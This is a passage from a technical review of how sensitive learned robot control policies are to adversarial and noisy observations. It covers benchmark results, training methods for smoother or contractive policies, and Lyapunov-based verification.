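Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step, and $\bar D$ measures how much the errors change the policy's action probabilities, averaged over the states the policy normally visits. $\bar D$ ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). This corrects a constant in the 2020 bound, although the difference is only about 1% when $\gamma = 0.99$.

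With that discount factor and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is $20{,}000\,\bar D$. The discounted return can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if $\bar D$ is below 0.5%. For a deterministic policy, any change in the action, however small, counts as 1. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for most policies that run without exploration noise.

Andam and colleagues also ran a much larger set of attacks. They tested eight training methods meant to protect against false observations on three simulated robots, with 2,328 differently configured attackers for each combination. On the walker, the policy with the highest normal return, 6,403, had the lowest return under attack, 185. Another policy had a lower normal return, 4,800, but its return under attack was 4,444. On the hopper, no method had a return above 1,487 under attack.

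Testing a policy against only one type of attack can also be misleading. One of the walkers still earned 3,108 against one family of attackers but only 1,603 against another. The published figures probably overstate how well typical policies hold up, since the researchers selected the most robust candidate for each method. A full set of attacks on one policy took 1,382 processor-hours, which may explain why earlier studies used far fewer attackers.

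### Errors in camera images

The gap between random and chosen errors also appears in policies that act on images. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four algorithms related to Dreamer on 20 simulated tasks and averaged each agent's score over a range of error sizes, including zero. On the ten Control Suite tasks, the most robust agent averaged 82% of the maximum score under random noise and between 35% and 42% under five kinds of chosen errors.

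They then varied the timing of the errors on four of these tasks. For the same agent, the average scores under the five attacks were:

| Images with errors | Average score (% of maximum) |
|---|---|
| All | 52 |
| First half of the episode | 71 |
| Every second image | 74 |
| Second half of the episode | 78 |
| Every fourth image | 93 |

Errors in the first half of an episode did more harm than the same number in the second half. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute this to the agents' memory, which can retain a false estimate after the images become correct again. Memory may well contribute, but early errors also affect the robot's later physical state. A walker that falls early has to get up before it can earn much reward, even if its policy has no memory. Occasional errors did little harm, presumably because feedback control had time to correct the effects of one before the next.

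### False orientation readings on a real robot

The best hardware evidence comes from *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which attacked a walking policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 50 kilograms. The team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in tunnels and caves, had used this policy, and it rarely failed in the field.

A second network learned to choose false orientation readings of up to 3 degrees, along with walking commands of up to 0.5 metres per second and turning commands of up to 0.5 radians per second. To keep the attack realistic, the researchers limited how quickly each value could change. The attack destabilised the robot on flat ground, both in simulation and on hardware, where they stopped the test just before it fell. When they scaled the orientation errors down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in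 both settings. (A new attack trained specifically for 2 degrees might still have succeeded.)

An error of 3 degrees is realistic, because motion-capture cameras showed that the robot's own orientation estimate was at times wrong by almost that much, even on a flat indoor floor. But ordinary estimation errors aren't coordinated with the operator's commands, and in simulation, neither false orientation readings nor harmful commands alone were enough to cause a fall within these limits. The experiment therefore shows a weakness but doesn't measure how often it would cause a fall in normal use.

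Orientation errors can also corrupt the estimated speed of the body. If the estimated tilt is wrong by 3 degrees, an estimator that relies on accelerometers counts about 5% of gravity, or 0.5 metres per second squared, as sideways acceleration. Without correction, the speed estimate would be wrong by 0.5 metres per second after one second. Legged robots can correct this drift by treating a planted foot as a fixed point, but that works badly if the foot slips. Shi and colleagues left the speed readings unaltered, so they did not measure how much drift in the speed estimate the policy could tolerate.

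They also compared random tests with learned attacks on a simpler policy in simulation, using pushes instead of false readings. Four standard tests with random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials. A learned sequence of pushes, within the same limit of 100 newtons in each direction, made the robot fall every time. No falls in 1,000 independent trials is strong evidence that fewer than about 0.3% of random sequences cause a fall, but it is almost no evidence of what the worst sequence would do.

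People didn't find the weakness easily either. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, and only three succeeded. Their successful attacks took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for the learned attack.

### Hidden loads and surfaces

A policy can also receive correct readings that leave out something important. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied a four-legged robot with an arm on its back. They kept the robot's walking policy fixed and, in simulation, applied a sideways force of 0, 30 or 60 newtons that its sensors didn't measure. The robot's sideways speed and roll differed systematically between the three forces, even where the observed state was the same.

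This limits prediction even if the closed loop is stable. A forecaster who pools data from all three forces will predict a motion in between, which may not match the motion under any one force.

As a result, the gripper missed its target path by 4 to 10 centimetres on average when the controller used a fixed model of the robot's motion. The tests used two different arms, each mounted in three positions. Learning from all recent data reduced the error to between 4 and 6 centimetres. The researchers' method, which gives less weight to unusual responses such as those during a shove, reduced it to 1 or 2 centimetres.

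On the real robot, the path-following error fell from about 10 centimetres to about 2 as the method learned. Three shoves by hand moved the gripper 40 to 54 centimetres off target before it returned. The hardware tests included no rival method, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the special weighting.

Hidden surfaces can make it harder for a robot to keep its balance. In Shi and colleagues' hardware tests, an ANYmal robot running the original policy quickly lost its balance when they disturbed it on a wet whiteboard and on a soft mattress. They don't report the number of trials, so the tests illustrate the problem but don't give a failure rate.

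### Moved cameras and unfamiliar starting poses

Vision-language-action models often score above 95% on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces 10,030 variants of these tasks, made by changing the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of objects. Each model gets one attempt at each variant.

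Across the ten models tested, changes to the starting pose and the camera reduced success the most. OpenVLA-OFT solved 97.1% of the original tasks and π0 solved 94.2%, but π0 solved only 6.0% of the benchmark's tasks with a changed starting pose. Image noise did less harm to these two models, which still solved more than three quarters of the tasks with noisy images.

These changes are much larger than ordinary sensor errors. The benchmark moves the camera up to twice as far away or 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. It also changes the arm's starting joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, or about 6 to 29 degrees if the unit is radians. Changing the starting pose doesn't make the observation false, because the arm really is in the new pose. The scores therefore measure how well a policy copes with unfamiliar situations, and are only weak evidence of how it handles small errors in familiar ones.

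Newer models cope much better than π0 and OpenVLA-OFT. The table compares those two with results from four papers from October and November 2026: *Leap-VLA*, *RoboSeed* (which tested ABot-M0), *ΔWAM* and *E0.5*. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Model | All changes | Starting pose | Camera position |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 53.6 | 6.0 | 13.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6 | 31.9 | 56.4 |
| Leap-VLA | 69.2 | 68.4 | 77.2 |
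| ABot-M0 | 80.0 | 60.8 | 65.7 |
| ΔWAM | 87.8 | 96.2 | 60.9 |
| E0.5 | 88.8 | 83.7 | 84.4 |

ΔWAM's total score is hard to reconcile with its scores for each kind of change. With the benchmark's usual number of tasks of each kind, even a perfect score on noisy images would give a total of only about 83%. The individual scores still show that a model can handle nearly all changes in starting pose but fail often when the camera moves.

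A policy with a good average success rate can also be weak against particular kinds of noise. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports 74.2% success on noisy images overall, but between 39% and 47% on three types of noise at the highest severity. In Fei and colleagues' tests of OpenVLA-OFT, two changes together did more harm than their separate effects would predict. For example, if each change alone left 80% of the original success rate, both together would leave less than 64%.

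A second camera can provide some protection. When the researchers blacked out the main camera but left the wrist camera working, three models still completed between 43% and 67% of the tasks. When they blacked out both cameras, success rates fell almost to zero.

### Is failure gradual or sudden?

Average scores usually fall gradually as the changes get larger, but success on individual tasks can drop abruptly. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the object the robot had to pick up. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped sharply to zero once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place. π0.5, a stronger model, kept working up to about 0.4 units.

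The arm often went to where the object had been during training, and it made the same grasping motion even when the researchers removed the object. This is almost the opposite of chaos, because a large change in the observation hardly affected the motion. Such a policy would score excellently on a test that measured only sensitivity, even though the arm moved predictably to the wrong place.

Displaced objects remain difficult for some systems, but not all. In *META-Robot* (2026), a robot that combines stored skills completed only 8.2% of long LIBERO-PRO tasks with object positions swapped. *SCOPE* (2026), which uses control programs instead of a single network that maps images to actions, reports success rates of mostly 90% to 100% on shorter LIBERO tasks with changed positions. The tasks differ too much to compare these results directly.

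Success seems to decline more gradually on LIBERO-Plus. From the easiest of five difficulty levels to the hardest, SimpleMemVLA's success rate falls from 90.5% to 56.3%, and Leap-VLA's from 80.4% to 53.3%. However, Fei and colleagues assigned the levels according to how often four other models succeeded, so some decline is expected. The average could also fall smoothly if thousands of tasks each failed suddenly at a different point, and one attempt per variant is too few to rule this out.

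*Keep on Going* (2025) argues that humanoid walking policies are vulnerable mainly in certain critical states, so disturbances spread evenly over time mostly occur in states where the robot is robust. This is consistent with the sudden missteps that Rahn and colleagues found after small changes to a policy's weights. It would also help explain why policies pass so many random tests.

Sudden failures can also distort safety scores. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) points out that an attack that ends an episode early can reduce the total number of violations while doing more damage. For example, a robot that violates a limit on 10% of its steps and falls after 50 steps records five violations, while one that violates the limit on 2% of its steps but completes all 1,000 records 20. It is therefore useful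 to report the violation rate and episode length together.

### What a public incident can tell us

Reports of robots moving violently rarely include enough detail to identify the cause. In November 2025, CNBC reported that a former safety engineer had sued Figure, a maker of humanoid robots. According to the complaint, a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed the engineer for poor performance.

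If the account is accurate, the robot was strong enough to injure someone badly. We can't tell from the account whether a false sensor reading, an unstable policy, a software fault or a broken part caused the malfunction, so blaming a learned policy's sensitivity would be conjecture. Investigators would need the robot's logged observations, commands and motor forces from just before the malfunction. They could then replay the observations through the policy and check whether it produced the violent commands.

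## Can training make a policy's behaviour more predictable?

Training can make a policy's behaviour more predictable, at least in simulation. Extra training made a humanoid's chaotic walking motion nearly repeat itself, without lowering the policy's return. Most other methods only make the policy react less sharply to its observations, which helps some robots and hampers others.

| Method | What training tries to reduce | Observations in the main tests |
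|---|---|---|
| Exponent regularisation | Spread of the futures that a learned model predicts | Simulated, with and without random noise |
| GIFT | Distance from one successful trajectory | Simulated, without added noise |
| Smoothness penalties | Changes in action between successive or neighbouring states | Simulated, and from a real drone |
| Explicit motion limits | Abrupt commands and fast joint movements | Simulated, and from a real humanoid |
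| Denoising imitation | Errors in the predicted next state | Simulated, with and without random noise |
| Contractive diffusion | Effect of the random numbers used to generate an action | Simulated, and from a real arm |
| Inner-product regularisation | Inconsistent reactions in similar situations | Simulated, and from a real arm with and without extra noise |

Exponent regularisation and GIFT directly target the separation of trajectories, but Young and Pugeault tested both only in simulation. The methods tested on hardware mostly change how the policy responds in a single step.

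### Penalising the spread of imagined futures

Dreamer V3 already learns a model of its environment, and Young and Pugeault used that model in 2024 to estimate how quickly trajectories separate. The model describes a situation by a hidden state, which summarises the past, and by discrete codes that it draws at random. Their regularisation adds the following calculation to each policy update:

1. Start three copies of the model from the same state and hidden state, and draw random codes for each.
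2. In each copy, let the policy choose an action, then update the hidden state, draw new codes and predict the robot's next state.
3. Calculate the variance across the three copies, both of the predicted states $S_t$ and of the hidden states $H_t$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the copies have run for 15 steps, and add all the variances to the policy's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Dreamer}} + \sum_{t=1}^{15}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S_t) + \mathrm{Var}(H_t)\big].$$

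Training then favours actions that earn reward and keep the three futures close together. More copies would give a better estimate of the spread, but Young and Pugeault used three to keep training time similar to ordinary Dreamer's.

This variance differs from a Lyapunov exponent because the copies receive new random codes and actions at every step, so they spread apart even if the loop doesn't amplify errors. Suppose the state is a single number, the loop multiplies gaps by $g$ per step, and the new randomness adds a variance of $q$. The variance then follows $v_{t+1} = g^2 v_t + q$. With an exponent of 0.161, as for Dreamer's walker, the variance reaches about $330q$ after 15 steps. Lowering the exponent to 0.14 reduces the variance by 38%, but lowering $q$ by 38% has the same effect without changing the exponent. A policy can lower $q$ by acting less randomly, or by staying in states where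 the model is confident.

The regularised policies had these exponents and returns:

| Task | Exponent without penalty | Exponent with penalty | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | +11.0 |
| Cart-pole balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | −8.1 |
| Cart-pole swingup | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | +85.0 |
| Walker stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | −11.4 |
| Walker walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | +2.1 |
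| Walker run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | +52.1 |
| Cheetah run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | −62.5 |

The standing walker improved most with regularisation, with a small error taking 35 steps to grow tenfold instead of 14. The walking walker barely changed, with an error of 0.0001 taking 66 steps to reach 1 instead of 57. Only the point mass had a negative exponent after regularisation. The swingup exponent rose, and the cheetah's fell slightly while its return dropped by 8%. With three training runs per task and no confidence intervals for the regularised exponents, the smaller changes could be due to chance.

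Young describes the penalty as a tuneable trade-off between performance and predictability. In these results, the return rose on four tasks and fell on three, so the penalty did not consistently reduce performance, but a heavier one might well reduce it more.

Young and Pugeault also tested the policies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation up to 1 added to every observation, although they had trained them without noise. The regularised policies received clearly more reward than ordinary Dreamer on four of the six tasks, and about the same on the standing walker and the cheetah. For an angle in radians, a standard deviation of 0.5 is about 29 degrees, so much of the test used errors far larger than a working joint sensor would make.

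The gains under noise don't match the changes in the exponents. The standing walker's exponent fell by far the most of the six, but its return did not improve, while swingup improved under noise even though its exponent had risen. The return may not reflect the benefit to the standing walker, because its noisy trajectories did stay closer together than before.

More generally, an exponent calculated from exact states doesn't measure how strongly a policy reacts to sensor noise. In the earlier system $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t$, the feedback $u = -1.2x$ removes any deviation in one step, so no policy converges faster. Under random sensor noise, however, it leaves deviations almost twice as large as the gentler $u = -0.37x$. Training for fast convergence alone could therefore make a policy perform worse with real sensors.

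### Rewarding closeness to one good trajectory

GIFT (global stabilisation via intrinsic fine-tuning) starts from a policy that has already learned its task. Young and Pugeault ran this policy from 128 starting states for 1,000 steps each and kept the sequence of observations with the highest return as a reference. They then replaced the task's reward with a new one and continued training.

Let $o^*_1, o^*_2, \dots$ be the reference observations. At each step, the computer finds the reference point $o^*_\ell$ closest to the robot's current observation $o_t$. The reward depends on how close the next observation is to the point that follows it:

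$$\hat r_t = \frac{1}{\kappa^2\,\|o_{t+1} - o^*_{\ell+1}\|^2 + 1}, \qquad \kappa^2 = \tfrac{17}{3}.$$

The reward is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 at a distance of 0.42 and 0.15 at a distance of 1. The distance includes every observed number, so the humanoid now loses reward when its arms drift, even if its torso is upright and moving at the right speed.

A robot that falls behind the reference can continue from the nearest point without catching up. Differences in timing can therefore persist, so the best exponent to expect for a walking robot is about zero. The table shows the factor by which GIFT reduced the exponent and how the return changed. A factor below 1 means the exponent rose.

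| Task | SAC: exponent fell by a factor of | SAC: return | PPO: exponent fell by a factor of | PPO: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 14 | 976 → 974 | 0.9 | 961 → 904 |
| Walker run | 8 | 759 → 735 | 1.7 | 656 → 635 |
| Humanoid stand | 11 | 937 → 962 | 3.2 | 84 → 13 |
| Humanoid walk | 56 | 920 → 940 | 2.4 | 28 → 4 |
| Humanoid run | 51 | 282 → 346 | 1.5 | 12 → 8 |

The SAC policy for the walking humanoid improved most, with its exponent falling from 0.192 to 0.0034 per step. By the simple formula, an initial error of 0.0001 would take about 2,700 steps to reach 1, up from 48. The exact number means little when the exponent is this close to zero, but the improvement is clearly large. At 0.0034, the error would grow only 30-fold over a whole episode.

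The humanoid's return also rose slightly. Young and Pugeault attribute this to fewer falls, and show an example in which the original policy fell but the fine-tuned one stayed upright from the same starting position. At least for this robot, making the motion more regular didn't reduce performance.

The results for PPO are much weaker. Young and Pugeault write that GIFT reduced the exponents of both algorithms by about an order of magnitude, but PPO's exponent fell by a factor of 3.2 at most. On the walker's walking task, PPO's exponent rose from 0.046 to 0.053, a change well within the uncertainty, and its return fell by 6%.

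The PPO policy had never learned to make the humanoid walk, so even the best of its 128 trajectories failed, and GIFT trained the policy to repeat that one. After this training, the PPO policy has an exponent of 0.0048 and a return of 4 out of 1,000. The exponent is nearly as low as that of the SAC policy, which walks successfully.

Young and Pugeault warn that convergence may be poor from starting states unlike those in the recordings, and that the reference may pass through regions that are hard to stabilise. A single reference also restricts what the robot can do. A humanoid that has to turn, stop and change speed on command would presumably need a reference for each command, or a way to combine them.

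The main experiments didn't include sensor noise. With an exponent near zero, the effects of sensor errors would persist without growing much. If independent errors each shifted the state by 0.0001, their combined effect after 1,000 steps would typically be about 0.003. That is small, but it is estimated from the exponent and hasn't been tested. GIFT also has the weakness described above, because its reward favours returning quickly to the reference and doesn't discourage steep reactions to noise.

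### Making the policy react less sharply

A simpler approach is to limit how much the action changes when the observation changes. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, subtract two penalties from the usual training objective $J$:

$$J - \lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\| - \lambda_S\,\|\pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar s_t)\|.$$

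Conditioning for action policy smoothness (CAPS) trains a policy with two penalties. The temporal penalty discourages changes in action from one step to the next. The spatial penalty discourages differences between the action in the current state and the action in a random nearby state $\bar s_t$, whose distance from the current state is similar to the expected measurement noise.

Reinforcement learning can produce jerky control even when nothing about the task requires it. Mysore and colleagues used a task where the best action equals the distance to a goal. Policies trained without penalties behaved almost like a switch, pushing hard one way and then the other, and oscillated around the goal. With the CAPS penalties, the response was close to the ideal straight line.

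The CAPS experiments covered four algorithms and four simulated tasks, with 11 policies trained for each combination. CAPS made the actions smoother in all 16 combinations. On the pendulum, the return fell for three of the four algorithms because the policies reached the goal more slowly. But smoother actions don't always reduce the return. The four-legged ant's average return rose with all four algorithms, although it varied greatly between training runs.

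The clearest drawback appeared on a real quadrotor drone, whose policy had to follow a pilot's rotation commands. The comparison included a conventional PID controller and an earlier learned controller trained with carefully tuned rewards.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| Earlier learned controller | 5.2 | 22.9 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.8 | 7.6 |
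| Spatial penalty only | 14.9 | 4.6 |
| Both penalties (CAPS) | 9.3 | 4.9 |

Compared with the earlier learned controller, CAPS used 79% less current but had a 79% larger tracking error. All ten CAPS policies were fit to fly, while most of those from the earlier method were not. The CAPS policies' tracking error was nearly the same in simulation and in flight, so engineers could predict from simulation how accurately the real drone would follow commands. The flights involved real sensor errors, but Mysore and colleagues didn't vary the size of those errors or measure whether nearby trajectories converged.

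*Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps only the temporal penalty, on the grounds that it had more influence on smoothness. In the drone results, however, policies with the temporal penalty alone produced much noisier motor commands in flight than those with both penalties. The spatial penalty covers the case where a sensor error makes the robot appear to be in a neighbouring state.

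A finished policy's commands can be filtered instead of retraining the policy, but the filter adds delay that the policy did not encounter in training. One of the filters that Mysore and colleagues tried caused a complete loss of control, even on the simple goal-tracking task.

### Limiting the slope directly

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a constant $L$ times the change in its input. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) applies this definition to policies. If $L$ is small, a small observation error can cause only a small change in the action. Researchers enforce limits on $L$ in two main ways.

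One way to make a policy's behaviour more predictable is to penalise how sharply its actions change with the state during training. *DAMP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, adds the average of $\|\nabla_s \log \pi(a\mid s)\|^2$ to PPO's loss. If the policy adds Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every state, this average equals the mean squared size of the policy's derivatives divided by $\sigma^2$. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by flattening the policy or, if it can also adjust $\sigma$, by making the actions more random. Because the penalty is an average, the policy can still be steep in states that the robot rarely visits.

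The other method is spectral normalisation. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) describes dividing each of the network's weight matrices by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch the difference between two inputs. With common activation functions, the network's outputs then can't differ by more than its inputs do, unless engineers rescale the outputs. This limit holds in every state, including those that never occurred in training.

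Neither approach guarantees a stable closed loop. The system $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t$ with $u_t = -kx_t$ is stable only if $k$ is between 0.2 and 2.2. Limiting the policy's slope to 1 excludes $k = 2.1$, which greatly amplifies sensor errors. Limiting it to 0.1 makes the system unstable, because any deviation grows by at least 10% per step. For $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + u_t$, which settles without control, any slope limit below 0.5 keeps the system stable. A balancing humanoid is unstable without control, like the first system, so too much smoothing can make it fall.

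In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) argue that a humanoid's arms and legs need different limits because legs have to react quickly to uneven ground, while arms mostly need to stay steady. Their method allows joint accelerations of 600 radians per second squared in the legs but only 20 in the arms, and sets separate limits for torque, joint speed and changes in the command. During training, once a joint reaches 70% of a limit, the episode may end, in which case the policy loses all later reward. The risk rises as the joint gets closer to the limit.

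They compared this with other ways of smoothing a simulated humanoid's motion. The return in the table measures only how well the robot followed the commanded velocity.

| Training method | Return | Change in arm commands (rad/s) | Change in leg commands (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic smoothness reward | 39.0 | 4.6 | 12.0 |
| Stronger smoothness reward | 36.0 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| Lipschitz penalty | 30.7 | 1.8 | 8.8 |
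| Separate limits for arms and legs | 35.0 | 0.7 | 5.0 |

The Lipschitz penalty reduced the return by 21% and still left the legs jerkier than two of the alternatives did. Separate limits gave the smoothest motion and reduced the return by about half as much. Making the approach to the limits stricter reduced violations further, but it also made the robot less agile, raising the average velocity error from 0.30 to 0.38 metres per second.

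On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, separate limits cut changes in the arm commands by 60% compared with the stronger smoothness reward, but hardly affected changes in the leg commands. Sensors on the head, torso and wrist recorded less rotation on all five surfaces tested, from carpet to gravel. When the robot carried an unfamiliar 1.2-kilogram load, the operator never had to intervene, but did with the comparison policy. This is good evidence of steadier motion with real sensors, though Panchal and colleagues did not test whether similar starts led to similar walks.

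### Training with false observations

Engineers can also add errors to the observations during training. For behaviour cloning with small random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\pi(s+\eta) - a\|^2 \;\approx\; \|\pi(s) - a\|^2 + \sigma^2\,\|J(s)\|_F^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the noise, $a$ the expert's action, $J$ the matrix of the policy's derivatives and $\|J\|_F^2$ the sum of their squares. Training on noisy inputs is therefore nearly the same as penalising the slope, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses. Unlike noise added to the expert's actions, it provides no examples of recovery.

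Training can give stronger protection if it uses the most harmful state error within a limit instead of a random one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues defined this worst-case problem in 2020, and they train policies with a penalty on the largest change in the action distribution that a permitted error can cause. However, Andam and colleagues compared eight methods and found that protective training doesn't always work.

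In *Denoising-based Contractive Imitation Learning*, Shen, Peng and Huang (2025) train a policy to remove errors before it acts. One network predicts the next state from the current one. A second network receives the current state and a noisy version of the expert's next state, and learns to output the clean next state and the expert's action. When the robot runs, the second network receives the first network's prediction in place of the noisy state.

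The second network is meant to move the prediction back towards states from the demonstrations, so that errors shrink. However, it could instead compute the next state from the current one without using the noisy prediction, and errors in the current state would then carry over into the new prediction. Shen and colleagues found signs of this when they trained with too much noise. The correction also applies to the predicted state, and the robot follows it only if the action is right in states outside the demonstrations. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee contraction.

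They tested it in simulation with ten demonstrations per task and increasing noise in the state. For pressing a button, the rewards were:

| Noise | Plain cloning | Cloning with noisy inputs | Denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,317 | 3,351 | 2,984 |
| 0.0005 | 1,354 | 1,795 | 2,632 |
| 0.001 | 1,329 | 1,329 | 2,588 |
| 0.002 | 1,266 | 1,287 | 1,862 |

Adding noise to the training inputs helped little. Denoising reduced the reward by 10% when there was no noise, but nearly doubled it at a noise level of 0.001. On a drawer-closing task, denoising still earned 4,002 at the highest noise level, compared with 824 for plain cloning. On a task that involved pulling a coffee mug, it brought no benefit and reduced the average reward without noise by 22%. Denoising therefore seems worth using only for tasks where noise does serious harm.

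The comparison also included Stable-BC, which penalises eigenvalues of the closed loop's derivatives and so targets convergence more directly. In a small driving simulation with two demonstrations, it earned 10.7 compared with 7.0 for plain cloning, but on the button and drawer tasks it tolerated noise no better than plain cloning. It needs a model of the robot's dynamics, and Shen and colleagues note that its calculations become impractical when the state has many dimensions.

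### Contraction inside a diffusion policy

*Contractive Diffusion Policies* (Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues, 2026) uses "contractive" in a different sense. A diffusion policy refines a set of random numbers into an action, and the paper's method penalises the derivatives that make nearby sets drift apart during this process. This makes the policy's actions more consistent for the same observation and reduces the effect of small numerical errors.

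The observation stays fixed throughout the refinement, so the method doesn't limit how much the action changes when the observation changes. It also doesn't require two of the robot's trajectories to converge. A policy could produce the same action every time it receives a given observation and still form a chaotic closed loop.

The method improves performance somewhat. On a set of simulated tasks with recorded data, its average score was 65.7, compared with 61.2 for the method it builds on. The advantage was larger with only a tenth of the data, when the network's errors are bigger. On a real Franka arm, with 20 trials per task, its success rate was often higher than that of a standard diffusion policy, especially on the harder tasks. The trials included ordinary camera errors, but Abyaneh and colleagues didn't vary those errors.

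Training with the contraction penalty took 14% to 20% longer than training with the methods it builds on. The penalty's strength also has to be tuned carefully, because too much contraction can merge different valid actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right.

### Ignoring only what is irrelevant

In *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue against making a policy less sensitive to every change in its input. A robot closing a coffee machine should ignore a banana that moves on the table but has to respond when the machine moves. A uniform penalty on sensitivity weakens both responses, so the robot loses some of its ability to correct its position.

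One method encourages the policy to ignore the same changes in similar situations. Let $J(s)$ be the matrix of the policy's derivatives at state $s$. Then $A(s) = J(s)^\top J(s)$ determines how strongly a small change to the state in any direction affects the action. During training, the method groups states where the policy responds to similar directions, averages $A$ within each group and calculates the eigenvalues of the average. If an action consists of $m$ numbers, the method leaves the $m$ largest eigenvalues alone and penalises the remaining eigenvalues' share of the total.

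Suppose that a single action responds to the machine's position with strength 1 in two states, and to the banana's with strength 0.3 in one state and −0.3 in the other. The average matrix has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.09, and the method penalises the 0.09. Training can remove this penalty by making the policy ignore the banana, without weakening its response to the machine. But if the response to the banana were 0.3 in both states, the second eigenvalue would be zero, so the method would not penalise this consistent response even if the banana were irrelevant to the task.

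The method worked well on a real Franka arm that had to close a coffee machine, stack two cubes and push a pot. With no extra objects, its average success rate was 75%, about the same as the 73% for plain behaviour cloning. When the policy also received the positions of an apple, an orange and a banana, the method succeeded 57% of the time and plain cloning 18%. A uniform penalty on the policy's derivatives achieved only 25% even without the extra objects.

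Measurements of the policies' responses support the objection to uniform damping. On the coffee-machine task, the uniform penalty reduced the policy's response to a displaced machine by a factor of about 3.4 and to displaced fruit by a factor of 3.2. Inner-product regularisation reduced these responses by only 6% and 19%, respectively. But inner-product regularisation made training 5 to 6.5 times slower in a test with 16 state variables, and Christie and colleagues haven't yet applied it to policies that act directly on images.

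They also tested sensor errors on the coffee-machine task with all three pieces of fruit. The camera system's position estimates already varied by about a millimetre between images, and they added random noise to every object's position. With 1 millimetre of added noise, inner-product regularisation succeeded in 50% of trials, the uniform penalty in 40% and plain cloning in 20%. At 1.5 millimetres, the rates were 40%, 30% and 10%, and at 2 millimetres both regularised policies failed. Each rate comes from only ten trials, so a difference of ten percentage points is a single trial. As noise increased, the success rate of inner-product regularisation fell about as quickly as the others, probably because a policy that still responds fully to the machine's position also responds fully to errors in measuring it.

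## What can be guaranteed before a policy is used where failures cause injury?

Engineers can prove that a learned policy will bring a system to its target if they know the system's equations of motion and it has no more than about eight variables. A walking humanoid has far too many variables for these proofs. For larger robots, the strongest guarantees come from a separate safety system that limits what the policy can do, together with a statistical bound on how often the policy fails.

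### Proving that a loop converges

A Lyapunov function $V$ gives every state a number, much like an energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Suppose there is a $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 such that

$$V(s_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(s_t)$$

for every state in some set, and the loop never leaves that set. Then every trajectory that starts in the set converges to the target, and the set is part of the target's region of attraction. With $\kappa = 0.1$, $V$ falls to about 0.5% of its starting value, or less, within 50 steps.

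The condition concerns a single step, so a proof doesn't require simulating long trajectories. But the condition has to hold at every one of infinitely many states, which no number of samples can establish.

The one-number system $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t$ illustrates such a proof. The policy is $u = -x$, and the motor can't push harder than 1. When $x$ is between 1 and 5, the motor is at its limit and moves $x$ to $1.2x - 1$, which is smaller than $x$. Above 5, $x$ grows despite the motor, so the true region of attraction runs from −5 to 5. With $V = x^2$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the condition holds only for $|x|$ up to about 3.98. The proof therefore covers about 80% of the true region, and a state outside the proven region may or may not be safe.

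Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, trained a policy, a state estimator and a Lyapunov function together. All three can be neural networks. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a box of states around the target. Build the policy so that it always gives the right action at the target, and build $V$ so that it is always positive elsewhere. The estimator predicts the next state from the equations of motion, and a network corrects the prediction by comparing the expected sensor reading with the real one.
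2. Search the box for states that violate the Lyapunov condition, by moving in the direction that makes the violation worse.
3. Adjust the weights to remove these violations, and to lower $V$ at states that should be inside the proven region. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search finds nothing.
4. Run a verifier to check the condition over the whole box, and use bisection to find the largest region for which the check succeeds.

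Steps 2 and 3 take little computation but prove nothing. The slow verifier runs only after training. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. For a box of states, the verifier encloses each nonlinear operation between an upper and a lower linear function, and combines these into guaranteed bounds on the whole expression. If the bounds are too loose to determine whether the property holds, it splits the box and repeats the process on each piece. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

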